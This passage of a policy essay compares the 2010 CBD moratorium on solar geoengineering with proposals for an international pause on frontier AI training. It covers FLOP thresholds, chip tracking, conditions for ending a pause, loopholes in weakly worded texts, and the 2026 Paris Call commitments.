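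Stardust, a company with operations in Israel and the United States, is a more serious test because it wants to build a complete system. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (October'2025)* (2025), a newsletter on the field, reported that Stardust had raised $60 million, bringing its total to $75 million, and hoped to have a sunlight-reflecting system by 2030. The company planned outdoor experiments with its own particles as soon as April 2026, reportedly inside a modified aircraft at high altitude. It is unclear whether they have taken place. Critics object that the company has not disclosed what its particles are made of. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)* (2026) describes such a complaint in The Atlantic, apparently about Stardust.

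Israel is a party to the CBD and the United States is not, so Stardust could choose where to operate. Paragraph 8(w) does not apply if the particles stay inside an aircraft. It would plainly cover regular releases large enough to change the climate, and Israel would be among the governments invited to prevent them. No government has yet had to decide whether to prevent such releases.

The field has meanwhile become more confident. In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a summit on intervening in the climate. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) described those involved as still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. A philanthropic program hosted the summit, and ARC's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit* lists mostly foundations as sponsors. DSG, a nonprofit that wants vulnerable countries to have more say in the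 field, sent two participants who wrote about the event. Their account, *Big ambitions, bigger questions*, describes pressure from some of those present to move faster with fewer constraints, as well as new entrants with large financial interests. Holding a conference does not breach the moratorium, but this one suggests that researchers and investors no longer regard outdoor work as off limits.

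### Why no state has deployed

As far as anyone has reported, no state has used solar geoengineering on a scale that would change the climate, either before October 2010 or since. That includes the United States, the most capable non-party, which never joined the consensus. If the moratorium were the main restraint, one would expect some difference between the years before and after it, or between the parties and the United States, but so far there has been none.

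This comparison can't rule out an effect, partly because governments have not been equipped to deploy solar geoengineering for most of the time the moratorium has been in place. No country has a fleet of the specialized aircraft that a program would need, and building one would take years. But Resources' *Addressing social science questions about solar radiation modification*, a report on a research workshop, says that a relatively small number of countries could deploy it alone "in the near future".

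The most explicit attempt to explain the restraint is AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger from a project on potentially profitable technologies that were passed up over worries about harm to others. Heninger puts the direct cost of adding particles to the stratosphere at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. He argues that large countries still abstain because nobody has done enough research to show that the risks are small. He attributes the lack of research to opposition from most climate scientists, which discourages funders, and to environmental groups' campaigns against particular experiments.

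The estimated benefits of geoengineering are about a thousand times its direct costs. But AI Impacts also estimates indirect costs, such as lost solar power and possibly poorer crops, at up to about $100 billion a year. If they are near that figure, the ratio falls to between ten and a hundred to one. The benefits would also be spread over the whole world and arrive decades from now, while the country that acted would pay and take the blame from the start.

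The summary of the case study gives a benefit to a single large country of at least tens of billions of dollars a year, but the body gives a net benefit of about $10 billion. Heninger seems to have inferred the lower figure from what large countries already spend on climate policy and expect to gain from it, which is a loose guide to what geoengineering would be worth to them. For the United States, $10 billion is about 0.03 percent of annual output. A president could easily decide that this was not worth a dispute with every country that had a bad monsoon afterward. If these figures are right, weak demand explains much of the restraint, and governments had less reason to try geoengineering than estimates in the trillions suggest.

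Heninger is also more confident about the risks than the argument supports. The case study is where Heninger calls them "much smaller" than the risks of letting climate change continue, but also says governments have not acted because they don't know whether the risks are small. Their doubt is reasonable if no one has done the experiments needed to find out. Scientists understand solar geoengineering's likely effect on global temperature fairly well but are still uncertain about other physical effects, according to Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*.

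More than 450 scientists had backed a call for a non-use agreement by 2023, according to ETC Group's *CBD needs to reinforce precaution against geoengineering to protect biodiversity and communities*. That shows many scientists object, but not what most scientists think. Others disagree publicly. *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026), a news item from the publisher Frontiers, reports one leading scientist's case for treating the technology as a serious option.

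Funding was scarce for a long time, and this probably did more than any treaty text to keep experiments few and small. Funding is now less scarce, as ARIA and Stardust show, even though paragraph 8(w) has not changed and the parties had reaffirmed it in stronger words just before the money arrived. This suggests that the paragraph was not what had kept money away.

Local protest has the best-documented effect on individual projects. It stopped the Kiruna flight, and OSPAR describes communities opposing trials of marine geoengineering, including one in Cornwall, because they felt poorly informed and consulted. But protest did not stop the Make Sunsets balloons or a British balloon that released a few hundred grams of sulfur dioxide in September 2022. Both operators launched without announcing it first. A state with an air force would have even less trouble getting past local objections. The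 AI Impacts study, published in March 2023, overlooks these launches. It counted two attempts at stratospheric experiments since 2010 and said that neither had happened.

Demand for geoengineering may also be growing. Lazard (2026) finds in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly see it as a way to gain a strategic edge. The United Nations now accepts that the goal of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees is out of reach, as Heatmap notes, and that makes drastic measures easier to defend. If governments have held back mainly because they had little demand for the technology, their past restraint is a poor guide to how they will behave once they want it.

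### What would show that the decision mattered

The case study's main text never mentions the CBD decision. It refers only to a "hodgepodge" of treaties designed for other purposes, and expresses doubt that unsettled international law would hold back a large country. That doubt is reasonable, but the decision could still have had an indirect influence. A funder might turn down an outdoor experiment because a moratorium makes it look disreputable, and a campaigner might cite the UN text to persuade a ministry that would otherwise have ignored the matter. Scarce funding and protest would then be partly effects of the decision rather than separate explanations for the restraint.

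In an article for SRM360, Horton calls the decision's consequences "primarily political". He says that it prompted some people to push for restrictions, but finds that no country has adopted the moratorium on solar geoengineering that the parties were invited to consider. He also calls the label "de facto moratorium" misleading. Governments' behavior suggests he is mostly right, though he gives too little weight to Mexico's announcement, since Mexico came close to adopting a moratorium.

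The best evidence that the decision caused the restraint would be a document written before the outcome was known, such as a permit or grant refusal that cites paragraph 8(w), or legal advice that a ministry could not proceed. Funding rules would also count if the decision led a funder to exclude work it had previously paid for. Examples of scientists dropping a proposal when told about the moratorium would help too. Statements by ETC Group or by officials already opposed to geoengineering are weaker evidence, since they would have objected anyway and a UN decision is convenient to cite.

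By that standard, the Mexican announcement is some evidence that the moratorium caused restraint. The ministry cited the moratorium while making policy, but it was also responding to a foreign company that had launched balloons without permission, which most governments would have disliked even without a treaty. The LOHAFEX dispute is better evidence, because one ministry used the 2008 decision against another and a ship had to wait, but that decision was more firmly worded than the 2010 one.

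Ocean iron fertilization is the one case where a before-and-after comparison suggests the moratoria had an effect. Scientists carried out about a dozen experiments at sea between 1993 and 2009, then none for more than a decade. The gap began soon after the CBD and London decisions, and researchers complained that the rules had made such work harder to propose. The rules were probably not the whole cause, because the LOHAFEX experiment had also given a discouraging result and ship time is expensive. Still, scientists knew how to do these experiments and had been doing them regularly before they stopped. There was no similar halt in solar geoengineering, which had hardly any outdoor experiments to stop in 2010 and has more now.

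## What the case suggests about a non-binding pause on AI

Researchers who ask whether the world could hold back AI have looked at geoengineering, but not at the 2010 decision. Korzekwa's *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023) draws lessons for AI from the AI Impacts case study of geoengineering, but never mentions the CBD. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists many technologies that states delayed or abandoned. The list includes the weather-control programs of the Vietnam era, which treaties ended, but neither solar geoengineering nor decision X/33. Uncited comparisons with the decision are therefore inferences from its text and record.

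Korzekwa expects the main lesson for AI to be the power of social norms. In geoengineering the norm was a taboo within a small research community, and one prestigious scientist could break it. After the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published an article on stratospheric particles in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. Korzekwa doubts that a taboo would work in AI, where many people have already built careers. Maas notes that states found it easier to give up a technology when its payoff was distant and uncertain, nothing profitable could be sold along the way, one institution controlled the work, or the public disliked it. Maas finds these conditions weaker or absent in AI.

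### What an AI pause would be for

In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, Herzog and Parson (2016) compared twelve past moratoria and sorted them by purpose. A risk-management moratorium suspends a dangerous activity while people study it and design controls. Biologists, for example, suspended experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them under safety rules. A bargaining moratorium stops parties from seizing an advantage while they negotiate, as when nuclear powers suspended weapons tests during talks on a test ban. In a moratorium rooted in principled conflict, opponents who think an activity is wrong in itself settle for a suspension because they cannot get a ban.

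Paragraph 8(w) seems to mix different reasons for a moratorium. Waiting for adequate science is risk management, and waiting for a global control mechanism would make sense as a way to gain time for negotiation. Some of the paragraph's supporters, such as Bolivia, objected to geoengineering on principle. Herzog and Parson count the decision among eighteen proposals for a geoengineering moratorium, and complain that most do not explain what good the moratorium would do or how it would do it.

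They also suggest that the conditions for ending a moratorium are a clue to its purpose. By that test, the detailed draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about managing risk. It would halt progress toward AI far more capable than humans at every mental task. The suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include a years-long record of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But a pause would also have to serve as a bargaining moratorium, because the United States and China would each be tempted to race ahead during the talks.

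Herzog and Parson argue that the research, rule-making or negotiation done during a moratorium contributes most to resolving the problem. The CBD parties commissioned reports but started neither a research program nor negotiations on a control mechanism. A pause on AI that followed the same approach would probably last without any progress toward ending it.

A risk-management moratorium is more likely to succeed when people inside the field support it, which they may do because they share the worry or want to avoid harsher rules from outside. An AI pause has some of this support. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. That split would make a voluntary pause hard to sustain, because companies that stopped would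 fall behind those that did not.

### The texts compared

Paragraph 8(w) covers intervention "on a large scale", whereas Scher and colleagues propose numerical limits. They measure a training run, the computation that produces an AI model, in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. They would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and not regulate smaller ones. They deliberately set the upper limit low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations.

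An inspector could apply that rule to a borderline case, which nobody can do with "on a large scale". But the limit goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, after five years a training run at the limit would reach a level of ability that had once taken about 240 times as much computation. The geoengineering footnote is vague, but it does not have this problem, because a tonne of sulfur dioxide cools the planet about as much now as it did in 2010.

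The CBD parties set conditions for ending the moratorium but didn't say who would decide whether they had been met. That is still more than most treaty-makers have done. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None of them sets out criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly specify how a dissatisfied member may leave.

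Finke compares several ways to decide when to relax limits on AI. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but a poor guide to whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research and society's preparedness is the best guide but is hard to define. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading AI data center.

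Finke's plan would give somebody the job of writing usable criteria, which the CBD parties never did. It also seems to reverse the default. Paragraph 8(w) stays in place until everyone agrees to lift it, but Finke's agreement would end after five years unless the members agreed on what comes next. A government that wanted to resume could therefore withhold its agreement until the five years ran out.

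The research exception is harder to copy. Herzog and Parson point out that the solar experiments scientists want to do now are far smaller than anything that could harm the climate. They describe a proposal for two thresholds, a high one for the moratorium and a low one below which research may proceed, leaving the range between them for later. The two FLOP thresholds look similar, but a small training experiment may reveal a method that makes every later run more powerful, while a balloon flight leaves a full solar program about as difficult as before. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

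They would therefore restrict some AI research whatever its scale, though they concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". An exception like the one in paragraph 8(w) would allow some of the work the pause was meant to stop. Without any exception, safety researchers could not do the experiments needed to end the pause.

The CBD parties could adopt their text without the United States because they were only issuing guidance. An AI pause that left out a leading AI country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They propose that the two governments lead a coalition and use export controls on chips, sanctions and, if those fail,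 other means of disrupting projects outside it. They say neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree.

Paragraph 8(w) has no verification beyond the later invitation to report. This matters less for full-scale solar geoengineering, because a state could hardly hide a fleet of aircraft or a layer of particles that satellites can see. AI training is harder to detect because it happens indoors, and Korzekwa notes that a data center training an AI may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine.

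Scher and colleagues propose that governments locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, high-end chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips, and governments would also rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. An AI pause with none of these measures would be weaker than the geoengineering decision, even if the wording were identical.

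### Paragraph 8(w) rewritten for AI

The following adaptation is an illustration, and no government has proposed it:

> Until an effective global control mechanism exists, governments are invited, in light of their own circumstances and priorities, to consider preventing large-scale AI training that may affect public safety unless it has an adequate scientific basis and they have appropriately considered its risks. They may allow small-scale research in a controlled setting if it is needed to obtain specific data and has first been thoroughly assessed.

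A company that wanted to train a much larger model could get around almost every phrase in a similarly worded AI pause. Its government could consider the invitation and decline it. If the government tried to apply the text, the company could split the work into several training runs, or keep improving an existing model, and say that none of this was "large-scale". It could also publish its own tests and conclude that the model would not affect public safety. The word "may" rules out that argument for solar geoengineering, but people disagree about whether a particular AI model is dangerous at all.

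The company could also present its safety report as the adequate scientific basis, since nobody has the authority under the text to reject it. The research exception might be the easiest to use. Developers learn something from every large training run, and a guarded data center is a controlled setting, so the company would only have to argue that the run was "small-scale". If these arguments failed, it could train the model in another country or keep the run secret.

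An AI pause could be drafted better than the 2010 moratorium was. A limit stated in FLOP would remove much of the argument about what counts as small-scale, and an independent panel could stop companies from judging their own evidence. But if the text only asked governments to "consider" a pause, each would still decide for itself. Stricter terms would give governments more to object to, and under a consensus rule one objection is enough to block the text.

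### Whether a weak text is worth having

The best argument for a hedged text is that governments will adopt it. Paragraph 8(w) went from bracketed draft to adoption in just over five months and still stands, whereas the binding London Protocol amendment is not yet in force. A weak text can also help officials who already want to act, as this one helped Mexico's environment ministry. An official who wanted to refuse a permit for an AI data center, or a funder wary of a project, could cite a similar text on AI.

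Scher and colleagues also favor starting with confidence-building and transparency measures that lead up to their full agreement. The CBD's record gives little reason to expect a weak text to become a strong one, since its parties still have no control mechanism for geoengineering sixteen years later.

Just Security's *Why a Global “Moratorium” on Solar Radiation Management Deployment*, an essay on a law and policy website, argues against negotiating a moratorium at all. Supporters would disagree about its terms, because some want to prevent solar geoengineering forever and others want to make research on it acceptable. The states most likely to act irresponsibly would stay out or demand weak terms, so the moratorium might restrain only those already inclined to be careful. It could also discourage research and be hard to end. The essay cites the CBD decision as a text that people remember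 as stricter than it is.

It recommends a looser norm instead, in which governments, funders and scientists would each declare deployment premature and continue research. They could start at once, without negotiating a treaty, and would not have to agree on when deployment would stop being premature.

The norm that deployment is premature suits solar geoengineering because research and deployment are still far apart. AI companies deploy each generation of models while they develop the next, so the equivalent norm would have to be that training more capable models is premature. One advantage over a treaty is that companies could declare this without waiting for governments. But they would have to stop something they already do, whereas almost nobody is yet able to deploy solar geoengineering.

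Commercial demand is probably the biggest difference between the cases. Governments have had little reason to want solar geoengineering. Korzekwa expects developers to capture the value of AI more easily than that of geoengineering, and in 2023 pointed to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI. Paragraph 8(w) has never been tested against an industry with large revenues, so its survival is weak evidence that a similar text could restrain one.

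A pause on AI would depend on fewer states than a moratorium on geoengineering. Herzog and Parson estimate that about a dozen states could undertake provocative geoengineering on their own, while most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China. Those two governments could in principle stop most of it, although this advantage would shrink as training became cheaper.

A body that meets as seldom as the CBD would have trouble keeping up with AI. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given level of ability would fall to roughly a ninth in the two years or so between conferences. Herzog and Parson suggested an initial term of about ten years for a geoengineering moratorium, which would be far too long to leave an AI threshold unchanged.

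Harm from AI might also begin before anyone deploys it. Solar geoengineering does direct physical harm only once it is deployed, so a pause on deployment is enough to prevent that harm. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must stop dangerous AI before training is finished, because afterward they would also have to control every use of the model. Korzekwa adds that a single powerful system might threaten the whole world. If so, a pause could fail completely even if most developers respected it. A rogue solar geoengineering program would be dangerous too, but its operator would have to keep spraying for years where other states could see it, which would give them time to respond.

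### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

More than 60 civil society organizations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Governments have been willing to sign much less. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which a group of governments and AI companies joined on 9 November 2026, does not include a pause. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, and noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

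The developers promise to support outside evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company satisfied with its current arrangements could therefore keep this promise without changing anything. The developers have committed to less than the CBD parties were invited to consider, although "commit" is a much stronger verb than "consider".

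The developers commit to having mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use. This promise is more useful for a future pause, although the developers do not say what level of risk would oblige them to use the mechanisms. The Paris signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format. If they do, a later body would have some shared evidence for deciding whether the science was adequate.

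Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

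He described something closer to the control mechanism whose absence the CBD parties cited in 2010, and did not ask for a pause. A year is very little time in geoengineering diplomacy, but AI gets much more political attention. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had already called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. President Trump instead brought technology executives together that month to sign an agreement that The Brussels Times describes as focused mainly on self-regulation.
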